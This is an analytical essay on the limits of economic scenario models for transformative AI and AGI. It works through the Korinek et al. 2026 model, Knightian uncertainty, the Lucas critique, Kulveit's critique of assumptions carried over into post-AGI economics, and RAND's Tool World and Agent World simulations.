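# The limits of scenario models: unknown unknowns and the economy after AGI

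## What a scenario model is, with one model taken apart

A scenario is a description of a course of events that could happen, with or without a probability. Planners use scenarios when the past gives them too little to extrapolate from, as with a possible war or a new technology. Some scenarios are plain narratives. Others come from a scenario model, a set of explicit rules, in equations or prose, that turns chosen assumptions into a scenario. Economists now build such models for artificial intelligence (AI), partly because their estimates differ so widely. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, note that published estimates of AI's effect on productivity span orders of magnitude.

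A scenario model contains two kinds of assumption. A parameter is a number the model needs as input, such as the share of tasks that AI can do. A structural assumption is a choice about which things exist in the model and how they affect each other, and changing the parameters can't alter it. For example, a traffic model that contains only cars and roads will never show a train, whatever number of cars its user enters.

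A forecast is a claim about what will happen or how likely it is. A scenario describes what would follow if its assumptions held, and it isn't a forecast unless its author adds a probability. For example, an engineer can work out which streets would flood if the river rose three metres without predicting that it will rise. The American economist Frank Knight complained in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) that economists reason from simplified premises and then forget, or let their readers forget, that the premises were unreal. People who use mechanics also assume away friction, but they are used to correcting for it. Knight thought the corrections needed in economics were much larger and much easier to overlook.

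Many AI scenarios concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Nobody has data from an economy where AGI is widely used, so anyone modeling one has to rely on assumptions even more than usual.

### Four kinds of ignorance

Imagine a refrigerator company in 1950 whose engineers model the harm their coolant gas could do. They do not know how often a refrigerator will leak. The leak rate is an uncertain parameter, because the model includes it but the engineers are unsure of its value. They also do not know whether leaks happen at random or in clusters, say from a bad batch of valves. This makes the model's structure uncertain, because the two possibilities need different equations. Finally, the engineers know that people will break open old refrigerators in scrapyards, but they have no figures for this and leave it out,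 which makes it a known omission.

None of the engineers considers that the gas might drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. Chemists first proposed this in the 1970s. In 1950 it is an unknown unknown, a possibility the modellers have not thought of, so they can neither include it nor list it as left out. The example has to come from the past, because a modeller who named an unknown unknown in her own current model would turn it into a known omission. The term "unmodelled risk" covers both the scrapyards and the ozone, since the model contains neither harm.

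Risk analysts draw much the same lines. *Don't know, can't know* (2011), an article about formal models in risk analysis, distinguishes five levels of uncertainty. Three are within a model and concern events, parameters and the choice of model. Uncertainty about events is chance, such as which refrigerator leaks when the leak rate is known. The other two levels are beyond the model, and consist of inadequacies that the modellers acknowledge and inadequacies that they do not know of. In lecture slides, the statistician David Spiegelhalter (2020) lists the levels at which modellers can acknowledge uncertainty, ending with the inadequacies of their best model, and then asks what to do about the uncertainties they have not acknowledged.

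### Knight's distinction, and what lies beyond it

Economists usually approach this subject through Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. In Knight's account, a business can treat an unpredictable future as an ordinary cost if it knows every possible outcome and the probability of each. A fire insurer, for example, does not know which houses will burn this year, but it knows roughly how many will. It charges every customer a premium, and the losses become a fixed expense like rent.

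Such probabilities can come from calculation, as with dice, or from counting past cases, as with fires. Often neither method is possible. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory. He will form an estimate and some sense of how far to trust it, but his situation is too unusual for him to check the estimate against similar cases. Knight uses "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. He acknowledges that the two differ by degree, because no two cases are entirely alike and no case is entirely unique.

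The manufacturer lacks probabilities, but he may well have a list of outcomes: the new capacity pays for itself, partly pays for itself, or fails to. Knight also describes a gambler who may look into an urn of black and red balls but may not count them. The gambler cannot work out the odds, yet he knows that every draw will be black or red. An unknown unknown is like a green ball in that urn when everyone placing bets has assumed there are only two colours. The event is missing from their list of outcomes, so they cannot give it even a badly guessed probability. A modeller can add a catch-all entry for "any other colour", but deciding how much probability it deserves is a separate and harder problem.

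A model whose output is a number can cover every possible outcome and still omit a cause. For example, GDP in 2030 will either be above today's level or it won't, so those two outcomes cover every case. But a mechanism that nobody foresaw could change the odds of each, and nobody could tell from the list of outcomes that it was missing.

### From tasks to output in the Anthropic Institute's model

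Anton Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory published their model of the US economy in September 2026 as a working paper of the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. An online explorer lets anyone change the inputs and see the resulting economy of 2030.

The model's basic unit is the task, such as reviewing contracts. An instance is a single performance of a task, such as reviewing one contract. The model divides workers into two groups. The cognitive occupations are managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers, who make up 62.4 percent of US employment. The other group is everyone else, from electricians to cooks. In the model, AI affects only the tasks of the cognitive occupations. A scenario consists of five inputs that describe AI and two that describe friction in the labour market.

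| Input | What it measures | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected mass | Share of people's tasks, weighted by pay, that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion share | Share of those tasks' instances that AI actually performs or assists with | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain | Rise in productivity on each such instance | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Automation share | Share of such instances that AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
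| Reinstatement ratio | New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Search discount | Effectiveness of looking for work in the other group, where 1 means no handicap | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Posting speed | Share of missing workers that growing occupations advertise for each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The values for affected mass, diffusion and gain are assumptions about 2030. Measurements are used mainly to set where the paths start. Korinek and colleagues set the affected mass for mid-2026 at 14 percent, based on data on how people use Anthropic's assistant Claude at work. They chose 10 percent for diffusion after looking at Census Bureau surveys of firms.

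The substantial scenario shows how the model turns its inputs into a productivity gain. AI can affect 30 percent of tasks and is used in 40 percent of their instances, so it is used in 0.30 × 0.40 = 12 percent of all instances. Productivity in each of these rises by 57 percent, or 0.45 on the model's logarithmic scale. Because people used to do these tasks unaided, the gain is weighted by labour's 60 percent share of national income. Overall productivity therefore rises by about 0.60 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.032, or 3 percent.

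GDP, however, ends up 8.3 percent above its no-AI path, mostly because there is more capital. When AI takes over a task, machines replace a person's work, and those machines have to be built. The capital stock in this scenario ends up 13.8 percent above its no-AI path. Capital earns a little over 40 percent of income, so the extra machines add between five and six percentage points to GDP. Slightly higher unemployment subtracts a fraction of a point.

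In all three scenarios, the capital stock is assumed to rise by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rent that capital earns, half the response in the study used as a guide. When the extreme scenario is rerun with a response of 1 percent instead of 3, GDP rises by 21.3 percent instead of 32.4, and the average wage falls 9.2 percent below its no-AI path. When it is rerun with unlimited capital at an unchanged rent, GDP rises by 43.3 percent and the average wage by 30.1 percent. So whether the average wage rises or falls in this scenario depends on how strongly the capital stock responds to rent, which is uncertain.

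The model next splits income between workers and owners of capital. In the substantial scenario, AI automates three quarters of the instances it touches, and one new human task appears for every four automated. Workers lose a net 0.75 × 0.12 × (1 − 0.25) = 6.75 percent of the work they had been paid for. Their share of income falls by slightly less because of the elasticity of substitution across tasks, which the paper sets at 0.5.

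This elasticity measures how readily buyers switch to whatever has become cheaper. At 0.5, a task whose relative price falls by 10 percent attracts only about 5 percent more relative demand, so total spending on it falls. Tasks are then like ingredients in a recipe. A baker with cheap flour still needs eggs, so eggs take up more of the bill. In the same way, the tasks that people still do take up more of total spending as their price rises, which gives workers back about 2 of the 6.75 percent. The rent on capital has also risen, and by the same logic this lowers the labour share by about 1.5 percent. In total the labour share falls by roughly 6.2 percent, from 60 percent of income to a little over 56, and the exact solution gives 56.1.

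The evidence for an elasticity of 0.5 is thin. The value traces back to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and the authors acknowledge that other estimates lie above one. With an elasticity above one, spending would shift from the tasks that people still do to those that AI had made cheap. The model also assumes that the same 0.5 applies to the choice between a contract review by AI and one by a person, as if the two were no easier to swap than a contract review and a sales call. Clients may well find the two kinds of review nearly interchangeable, in which case cheap AI reviews would replace human ones much faster.

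The two frictions determine how long displaced people stay out of work. In normal times, about one in seven people who find a job moves between the two groups. The paper infers from this that an hour spent looking for work in the other group is 17 percent as effective as an hour spent looking in one's own. It keeps that figure in the modest scenario and cuts it to 4 percent in the extreme one, on the grounds that an unemployed manager rarely becomes an electrician and that moving is presumably even harder when a large part of the group is trying to do it at once. Faster job posting partly offsets this, since employers in growing occupations advertise fastest in the extreme scenario. There is little evidence for the values chosen for either friction, because AI has not yet displaced enough workers for anyone to measure them well.

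Another parameter, the same in all three scenarios, determines how much of the damage falls on pay and how much on jobs. Korinek and colleagues assume that the cognitive wage closes half the gap to its market-clearing level each year. In the extreme scenario, if the wage adjusted immediately, cognitive workers would earn 42.2 percent less than on the no-AI path, and 2.6 percent of them would be unemployed. If it adjusted very slowly, they would earn 2.8 percent more than on that path, but 24 percent would be unemployed.

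### The results for 2030

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, percent above the no-AI path | 0 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| GDP growth, percent a year | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Labour share, percent of income | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Unemployment, all workers, percent | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers, percent | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |

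In the extreme scenario the country is a third richer than it would have been, and workers as a whole earn what they would have earned anyway. The arithmetic is short. Let income without AI be 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. With AI, income is 132.4. Workers receive 45.2 percent of it, which is 59.8, and owners of capital receive 72.6. Labour's slice shrinks by about a quarter while the pie grows by about a third, and the two changes cancel. (The authors' own table has labour income up by 0.5 percent where this calculation has it down by 0.3, because they add up the wage bills of the two groups. Either way the change is close to nothing.)

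Although the total is unchanged, the wage bill of the cognitive occupations falls by 31 percent, and that of all other occupations rises by nearly the same amount of money. Restoring cognitive workers to their earlier income would take about 9 percent of GDP, which the paper compares to Social Security and Medicare combined. According to the paper, no country has made transfers on that scale in response to technological change, and its framework doesn't cover which institutions could do it.

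Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios, which they state are not predictions. They say only that none of the three can be ruled out today. McCrory told the news site Axios, for its report *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, that the scenarios are "not predetermined" and are valuable partly for planning. That is a good reason to withhold probabilities, since people alarmed by a scenario may act and prevent it from coming true.

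Probabilities of a kind can still enter through the inputs. The paper surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, and so on, then ran the model on the answers of the 3,259 who had answered every question needed. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path, close to the substantial scenario. The respondents gave their beliefs about AI but did not forecast GDP, which the model's equations calculated from those beliefs. Anyone who quotes the 8.6 percent as what Americans expect is therefore also assuming that the equations are right.

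The model ends in 2030, and even its extreme scenario does not reach AGI. In that scenario, AI can affect 50 percent of all work, or about 80 percent of cognitive work, since cognitive work makes up 62.4 percent of the total. At a diffusion of 60 percent, AI takes part in a little under half of cognitive work. The model's curves level off at 100 percent of cognitive work, but only after 2030. To apply the model to an economy after AGI, we would need to know whether its assumptions still hold by then.

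### What the authors leave out

The paper openly states its omissions and, for some of them, indicates which way the results would move. The other directions in the table are inferences from how the equations work, so they are less secure.

| Left out of the model | Effect on GDP if included | Effect on unemployment if included |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | Lower | Unclear |
| Political economy | Unclear | Unclear |
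| Business cycles | Unclear | Unclear |
| Financial disruption | Probably lower | Probably higher |
| Feedback from layoffs to demand | Lower | Higher |
| Rapid progress in robotics | Higher | Probably higher |
| Feedback from research to automation | Higher | Probably higher |

A catastrophe before 2030 would lower GDP, although GDP is a poor measure of what people would lose in one. The model omits this risk, even though its publisher is familiar with it. Axios noted in the same report that three Anthropic researchers had just warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence.

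Political economy could raise or lower output. Opposition to data centres or a successful demand to pause AI development would lower it, while government subsidies for AI, meant to outpace a rival, would raise it. Taxes and transfers might have little effect on total output but greatly change who receives it.

For business cycles, the direction depends on which of the model's results one uses. In the model, the economy without AI grows at a steady 2 percent a year forever. A recession in 2029 would pull down GDP with or without AI, so the gap between the two paths might hardly move while unemployment jumped. A boom would do the reverse. Cycles also make it harder to tell which scenario is unfolding. According to the paper, data from the next year or two should indicate this, but Axios reports that separate economic shocks could obscure those early signals.

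A financial crisis would probably reduce the supply of capital, to which the model is most sensitive. Investors who had lost money on data centres would ask for higher returns before building more. In the rerun with scarcer capital, the extreme scenario's GDP gain drops from 32.4 to 21.3 percent, which gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. The table includes "probably" because a speculative boom before the crisis could raise output for a time.

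The paper states explicitly that its model cannot produce a spiral of falling demand, in which people who lose their jobs spend less, so other firms sell less and lay off more workers. This omission matters most in the extreme scenario, where almost one in five cognitive workers is out of work. In the modest scenario there are few layoffs to start a spiral, and spending on new data centres, which the model also omits, could easily outweigh its effect.

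Robots would raise output by automating physical tasks, but they would also do some of the work that displaced office workers would otherwise move into. In the extreme scenario, these workers move to occupations that AI does not touch, where wages are 33.6 percent above the no-AI path because labour has become scarce. Capable robots would ease that scarcity, so those wages would rise by less and the labour share would probably fall further. The main reason given for stopping at 2030 is that the model leaves out robotics.

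The last omission in the table matters most to anyone interested in AGI. AI does speed up research in the model, but only because a richer economy has a larger research budget, and physical tasks hold research back. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is just 0.6 percent above its no-AI path in 2030. Better ideas also do not improve AI itself. The paper describes its innovation effects as "likely a lower bound" and says that the model cannot generate an explosive acceleration. This is a structural assumption, because no setting of the parameters will produce such an acceleration.

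They defend the omission by suggesting that AI that improves AI can be thought of as already included in the assumed gain per task, which rises over time in the extreme scenario. That is a fair reading, but it means that the user enters by hand what the missing mechanism would have determined. On the page that hosts the explorer, *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic writes that the extreme scenario would likely require AI that improves itself. The equations therefore leave out the cause that the scenario most depends on. A modeller who added it would also have to remove its effect from the assumed gain to avoid counting it twice.

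The model also has some smaller gaps that skew its results in known directions. Displaced workers who change occupation immediately earn the going wage in their new one, whereas past studies cited in the paper found losses of ten to twenty percent among displaced workers who found new jobs, so the model understates the harm to individuals. It also assumes no productivity growth in tasks that machines already did before 2024, which, according to the paper, leaves out a possible source of growth and of support for the labour share. AI's value in unpaid household work is missing too, though most of it would not count towards GDP.

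These directions can't be added up to adjust the results, because the sizes of the effects are unknown and the omissions interact. For instance, a political backlash is more likely after mass layoffs, and a financial crisis is more likely after a boom.

### What the reviewers still dispute

Eighteen economists, including Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and David Romer, commented on an early draft. Anthropic reports that the authors acted on some objections and left others open, but doesn't say who raised them.

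One open objection is that the model does not follow individual workers, so it gives only a coarse picture of how displacement harms them. More than one reviewer thought the model may underestimate how far AI could speed up technological progress. Several wanted a clearer statement that the model omits demand from data-centre construction.

Some reviewers questioned whether the occupations exposed to AI will shrink. In the model, two forces push workers out of cognitive occupations: automation, less the new tasks it brings, and the labour saved when AI assists a worker. Because the elasticity of substitution is fixed at 0.5, neither force can turn negative, whatever values a user gives the five AI inputs, so cognitive occupations can only shrink as a share of the workforce. If the elasticity were above one and AI mostly assisted workers, these occupations could grow as a share, because customers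 would respond to cheaper legal or design work by buying much more of it. Published estimates lie on both sides of one, so the reviewers' doubt is reasonable, and the decline of cognitive employment in all three scenarios is weaker evidence than three separate results would be.

The remaining objections concern the choice of scenarios. Some reviewers considered the extreme one closer to a thought experiment than to a scenario, while others thought the modest one understates what is already visible in the data. Both complaints are about likelihood, and the paper can leave them open because it assigns no likelihoods to its scenarios. Someone who has to decide between spending on retraining and spending on income support has to judge how likely each scenario is.

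Reviewers had also pointed out that AI may raise the returns to capital, and that wages in exposed occupations may diverge from wages elsewhere. The published version includes both effects, and they account for much of the dramatic change in the extreme scenario. They are there because someone reading the draft thought of them, and the same is true of every caveat in the paper. The caveats can therefore list only known omissions. A possibility that none of the five authors or eighteen reviewers thought of is missing from both the caveats and the equations.

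## Checking which assumptions would fail in an economy after AGI

Structural assumptions are easier to find than unknown unknowns because they are in the model's equations, even when the modeller never stated them. Anyone can therefore go through a model before AGI arrives and check which of its assumptions would still hold in an economy where AGI is widely used.

### Why models fitted to the past break

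Economists fit many of their models to past data and use them to forecast. This works as long as the system that produced the data keeps working in the same way. A structural break is a change in that system after which relationships estimated from past data no longer hold.

The American economist Robert Lucas described one way a model's assumptions can fail in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). People adapt to the policies they live under, so a relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another. One of his examples was household spending. Suppose people used to spend $30 of every extra $100 they received, because most extra income was a windfall they did not expect again. The government now gives everyone an extra $100 a month for life. A model fitted to the old data predicts that people will spend $30 of it each month, but they may spend $90, because they expect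 the money to keep coming and have little reason to save it.

The Lucas critique holds that behavior measured under one policy may not predict behavior under another, because people adjust to the policy they expect. It applies to plans to support people whose work AI has taken over. A trial that pays a basic income for two years measures what people do when they know the payments will stop. Someone who uses the trial's numbers to model an economy where everyone lives on such payments permanently is making the mistake Lucas described.

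Lucas wanted economists to build models from things that policy changes do not affect, mainly people's preferences and the available technology. AGI is a change in technology, and it may change preferences too, so models built this way are less reliable for predicting the effects of AGI than those of a new tax.

*Unpredictability in economic analysis, econometric modeling and forecasting* (Hendry and Mizon, 2014) studies shifts that nobody anticipated. A shift in a long-run average is especially damaging to forecasts, because many forecasting models assume that a variable will drift back towards its old average. Suppose growth has averaged 2 percent a year, and half of any departure from 2 usually disappears within a year. If growth then rises to 5 percent and stays there, a model fitted to the earlier data will forecast 3.5 percent every year, 1.5 points too low, until someone re-estimates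 it.

Standard models assume that households and firms have expectations that are right on average. Hendry and Mizon argue that expectations based on today's probabilities will be wrong on average if those probabilities shift tomorrow, so a model's theory of behaviour fails at the same time as its forecasts.

A forecaster can recover quickly after a break by starting from the latest figures instead of the old average. This doesn't help people modelling AGI, who have to decide before the break. They have to work out what would change from the assumptions themselves.

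### The check, applied to six assumptions

The check starts from a single conclusion of the model, such as "wages rise", because an assumption can be vital to one conclusion and irrelevant to another.

1. List the structural assumptions. For each quantity in the equations, ask who or what it counts, who owns it, and what limits its supply.
2. Ask what AGI would do to each assumption. It might leave it alone, weaken it, or make its terms meaningless.
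3. Ask whether the assumption's failure would reverse the conclusion, change its size, or make no difference.

Much of the material for the first two steps comes from *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2026). He describes an economic model as a projection of a very complicated reality onto about ten numbers and a few equations. In his view, the mathematics is usually right, and the errors come from the choice of what to project. He thinks most economic modelling of the post-AGI world is irrelevant or misleading because it carries over assumptions so basic that economists rarely state them, six of which he discusses.

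Standard models assume that only people consume. Firms earn profits for human owners, who then spend them. If AI systems owned assets and had goals of their own, their spending should probably count as consumption too, and output could then grow without any person being better off.

Economists mostly assume that people's preferences are stable and take them as given. Kulveit compares people dealing with far more capable AI to a five-year-old whose parents can change what she wants, often just by pointing out consequences. If sellers can change buyers' wants this way, a purchase becomes poor evidence that the buyer gained from it.

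The assumption that **property rights are secure** might fail after AGI. Ownership often depends on a record in a database that a state or company runs, and on the state's power to enforce it. If AI weakened the state or changed who influences it, that record might be worth little. Jean-Paul Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) explores an unlikely but severe case in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, leaves open which institutions markets full of AI agents would need.

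**Firms have boundaries.** The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a company does work in-house when that costs less than buying it on the market. AI could lower both costs, so firms might grow, shrink or become hard to tell apart. One reader of Kulveit's essay expects buying and selling to cost more instead, because AI makes fraud easier.

**Agents can be counted.** To judge how competitive a market is, an economist has to know how many competitors it has. A thousand copies of one AI model might act as a thousand rivals or as a single bidder. Copies may also split, merge and share what they have learned. The essay *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* adds that today's leading models have similar abilities and rarely specialise, which removes one of the usual reasons to trade.

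**Capital and labour are different things.** People can own capital and build more of it, but they can't own workers or quickly increase their number. An AI system could be owned and copied like a machine while it learned and made decisions like a worker, so a modeller has to decide whether to count it as capital or labour, and the choice affects the result.

Another reader proposed a seventh assumption, that markets are close to perfectly competitive, which seems doubtful when a few companies make most of the advanced chips. No such list is complete. The table below shows the third step for Kulveit's six assumptions. Its entries are judgements about typical models, and someone checking a particular model would need to make their own.

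| Assumption that fails | Conclusion it could reverse | Conclusion likely to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Only people consume | More output makes people richer | Output grows quickly |
| Preferences are stable | People gain from what they choose to buy | Labour's share of income falls |
| Property rights are secure | Savers keep the returns on their capital | AI can do most work |
| Firms have boundaries | Many firms share each market | Pay falls where AI does the same work cheaply |
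| Agents can be counted | Rivalry among AI sellers keeps prices low | AI can do most work |
| Capital and labour differ | More machines mean higher wages | Output grows quickly |

### How a true theorem can leave people without a living

Economists often answer fears about automation with David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. It holds that two parties can both gain from trade, even if one is better at everything, as long as each specialises in what it gives up least to make.

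| | Reports per hour | Letters per hour | Reports given up per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Person | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The AI is a hundred times faster than the person at writing reports and twenty times faster at writing letters. The person still has the comparative advantage in letters, because she can write ten letters in the time she takes to write one report, while the AI can write only two in the time it takes to write one.

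Now suppose there is only one such AI and a report sells for $20, so an hour of the AI's time is worth $2,000. In an hour the person writes ten letters, which saves the AI three minutes, worth $100. The AI's owner gains by hiring her at any wage below $100 an hour. This is the happy case economists usually have in mind.

Suppose instead that anyone can run another copy of the AI for $1 an hour. Competition drives the price of a report down to 1 cent and that of a letter to half a cent. The person's ten letters an hour now earn her 5 cents. The theorem is still true, since she would earn only 1 cent an hour writing reports. But if food and a room cost her $10 a day, she would need 200 hours of work to pay for one day.

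Kulveit argues that the theory depends on opportunity cost, which is what someone gives up by doing one thing instead of another. A lone AI that writes letters gives up writing reports, but if its owner can copy it, a copy can write the reports for only the cost of running it. He adds that small frictions can push a low wage to zero. If checking an hour of her letters cost an employer 6 cents, the employer would not hire her at any wage.

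In this example, the person earns one twentieth of what an hour of AI costs, so she makes $10 in a ten-hour day only if that hour costs at least $20. Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result in a general model of growth after AGI, where wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing resources that could do the same work. This can be much higher than the electricity bill. If chips are scarce and their owners can use them to design valuable drugs, an hour of computing may cost hundreds of dollars, and the person writing letters would earn far more than $10 a day.

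Whether a wage covers subsistence also depends on prices. If AI makes food and housing cheap enough, 5 cents might cover a day's decent living. But food production needs land and energy, and data centres compete for both. The claim that wages would fall below subsistence therefore also assumes that computing becomes cheap, and that its price falls faster than the prices of the things people need to live.

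### Ten assumptions at 60 percent each

Kulveit illustrates how fragile a long chain of assumptions can be. Suppose a result depends on ten assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, and would flip if any of them were wrong. All ten then hold in about 0.6 percent of possible worlds (0.6^10).

The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the ten assumptions being independent and on any single failure overturning the result. If only three of them could overturn it, the result would survive with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6 percent. If all ten matter but each failure has only an even chance of overturning the result, the result survives each assumption with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and all ten with probability 10.7 percent.

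The assumptions are also unlikely to be independent, because several could fail for the same reason. Suppose that in half of all worlds AI systems remain obedient tools, and each assumption has a 90 percent chance of holding. In the other half they become autonomous actors, and each assumption has a 30 percent chance. Each assumption still has a 60 percent chance overall, but all ten hold in 17.4 percent of worlds, almost thirty times Kulveit's figure.

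Dependence between assumptions can also support his argument. He complains that some economists assume both that comparative advantage will keep human work valuable and that AI is a kind of capital that firms can freely copy. These assumptions are in tension, as the letters showed, and two assumptions that contradict each other can't both hold. If ten assumptions each have a 60 percent chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold could be anywhere from 0 to 60 percent, depending on how they are related.

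All these figures measure how often an argument holds, but its conclusion may still be true for a different reason. A modeller using the calculation should count only the assumptions she marked in the third step as able to reverse the conclusion, and treat those with a common cause as a group.

### What the economists can say in reply

The strongest objection to Kulveit's essay comes from a reader in its comments section. He agreed that economists can build rigorous but misguided models, but asked for an example of a conclusion that fails once some consumers are AIs, or once AI can change what people want. Models that predict explosive growth or a falling labour share did not seem to him to depend on whether either was true. He is largely right about those conclusions. Machines that can do all work produce a great deal whoever buys the output, and the labour share falls whether or not advertising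 has shaped people's tastes.

Kulveit answered that he had not wanted to dissect individual works, but he named two. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu, predicts small gains, and Kulveit put the chance that its central assumptions hold at roughly one in a thousand. He put the chance at roughly one in a hundred for *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

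Trammell and Patel think the French economist Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past when he argued that wealth tends to become ever more unequal unless governments redistribute it. Until now machines have needed workers, so as the rich accumulated machines, labour became scarcer by comparison, wages rose and the return on further machines fell. This limited inequality. Once AI and robots can do all the work, extra machines no longer need workers, and this limit disappears. Suppose two families then live entirely off equal fortunes that earn 10 percent a year. One reinvests 80 percent of its income and the other 40 percent. After fifty years the thriftier family is 6.6 times as rich, and the gap keeps growing.

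This argument already drops the assumption that capital and labour do different jobs, so one of Kulveit's main complaints doesn't apply to it. The assumption that property rights stay secure is a more serious problem. If a government or an AI system seizes the fortunes, the families' savings rates no longer matter. Heavy taxes on capital, the remedy Trammell and Patel discuss, also require states that can still find capital and tax it. Their claim that nothing in the market would stop inequality from growing holds up better than any claim about who will own what in 2100.

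In an interview with Patel, Trammell explained that we can learn little about full automation from the past because, in a sense, nobody has ever completely automated anything. People worked somewhere along the supply chain of every machine. Some people find it reassuring that workers have received about 60 percent of income through two centuries of new machinery, but that record can't show what happens once production needs no human work.

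Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, suggested in the same interview that human involvement could remain scarce. He uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that people value partly because a human made them. A customer may want a human ballerina or barista even if a robot performs as well. Imas pointed to Ricardo, who correctly foresaw that machines would take over the jobs of his day and feared mass unemployment. Ricardo did not foresee that cheap manufactured goods would leave people with more to spend on services. Two centuries later, the share of Americans of prime working age who have a job is near a record high.

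Patel objected that money would leave this human economy, because the barista spends part of her wage on goods from automated factories, which buy nothing from her. Both arithmetic and history support him. If 40 percent of output goes into building more machines, and machines do the building, consumers would have to spend every remaining dollar on human services just to keep labour's share at 60 percent. People once bought their clothes from a tailor and heard music only when musicians were in the room, but most switched to factory-made clothes and recordings when these became cheap. Some human services will surely keep their value, but they are much less likely to employ most people at good wages.

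Imas does not forecast that they will. He thinks economists have been terrible at forecasting and should use models to work out what would have to be scarce for a given outcome to occur. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, is similarly conditional. It ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that AI automates increasingly complex ones. If there are always harder tasks that people can do, and automation is slow enough, wages can rise forever. If human ability has a ceiling and AI reaches it, wages collapse, and they can fall even earlier if automation outpaces the building of new capital. In the same reply to readers, Kulveit named Korinek as his main example of an economist who avoids the mistakes he criticises.

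Kulveit and economists like Korinek disagree less than the essay's title suggests. Kulveit accepts narrow models if their assumptions are clearly marked. These economists say what follows if named assumptions hold, without claiming that the assumptions do hold. Kulveit objects that other people drop these conditions when they summarise the work in blog posts and tweets. The objection is fair, and careful mathematics in the original work does not address it.

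### Two worlds from one growth model

RAND, an American research organisation, has published a model that shows how much can depend on a single structural choice. Tobias Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, imagines two futures. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, it can replace workers and researchers entirely, and firms can make as many AI agents as their computing hardware supports. Both have the same equation for output:

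output = capital^0.35 × (technology × labour)^0.65

In Tool World, labour is the number of human workers. In Agent World, it also includes AI agents, each counted as one to ten people. Agents also join the research workforce, where they speed up the growth of technology.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, with different values for the uncertain parameters.

| | Mean growth, percent a year | Median growth, percent a year | Mean GDP in 2045, no AI = 1 |
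|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8 | 4.6 | 3.68 |

Sytsma calls the gap unsurprising, since he defined Tool World as an economy limited by the number of people. The parameters mainly determine the size of the gap. The most important parameter is the number of agents that a unit of computing can support, which he varies by a factor of a thousand because nobody knows its true value. In about 2 percent of runs, with inefficient agents and little computing power, Tool World does slightly better.

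The equation also affects wages, which Sytsma doesn't discuss. Suppose firms add enough agents to double the total supply of labour while capital and technology stay the same. Output rises by 57 percent, and each human worker's wage falls by about a fifth until firms build more capital. Labour as a whole always receives 65 percent of income in this model. But if agents supply nine tenths of the labour, their owners collect nine tenths of that 65 percent, and people get 6.5 percent of income for their work. Blurring the line between capital and labour therefore doesn't change the growth result, but it means that a constant labour share no longer guarantees people a constant share of income for their work.

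Agent World's advantage could shrink or reverse if two other assumptions fail. Sytsma treats agents and people as perfect substitutes, and acknowledges that growth would be significantly lower if each needed the other. He also assumes that the agents are safe. He calculates that safety benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times 2025 GDP, depending on one's attitude to risk, would make Tool World the better choice up to 2045.

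The results for the two worlds roughly match the two sides of a long dispute between economists and technologists. In Tool World, AI adds 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, and Sytsma notes that Acemoglu's estimate is 0.10 to 0.16. Agent World's average is near the 5 percent growth that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has called plausible. The most extreme runs resemble the explosive growth that some technologists expect. Much of the dispute is about what AI will be able to do, though people often describe it as one about economic theory. Many economists accept very fast growth once they grant that AI can do everything, and if it could not, many technologists would accept slow growth.

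The rest of the disagreement is about bottlenecks. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2019 that the steps which still need people could limit growth even if AI did most research. If human steps take up a tenth of a project's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project goes only ten times faster. Automating the human steps too removes that limit. Automating nearly all the work can therefore lead to a very different economy from automating all of it. Sytsma's simulations have a similar threshold, with AI agents bringing modest gains until they make up about 90 percent of the research workforce, after which growth takes off.

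Technologists have the stronger argument if AI can soon do every step, including laboratory work and construction, but economists do if a few steps can't be automated for decades. The academic literature may understate the chance of the first case. An economist who commented on Kulveit's essay wrote that reviewers hate unfamiliar set-ups and that publishing papers on transformative AI is a nightmare. If others have the same experience, a large number of papers predicting modest growth is weaker evidence than it looks.

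### Firms made of copies

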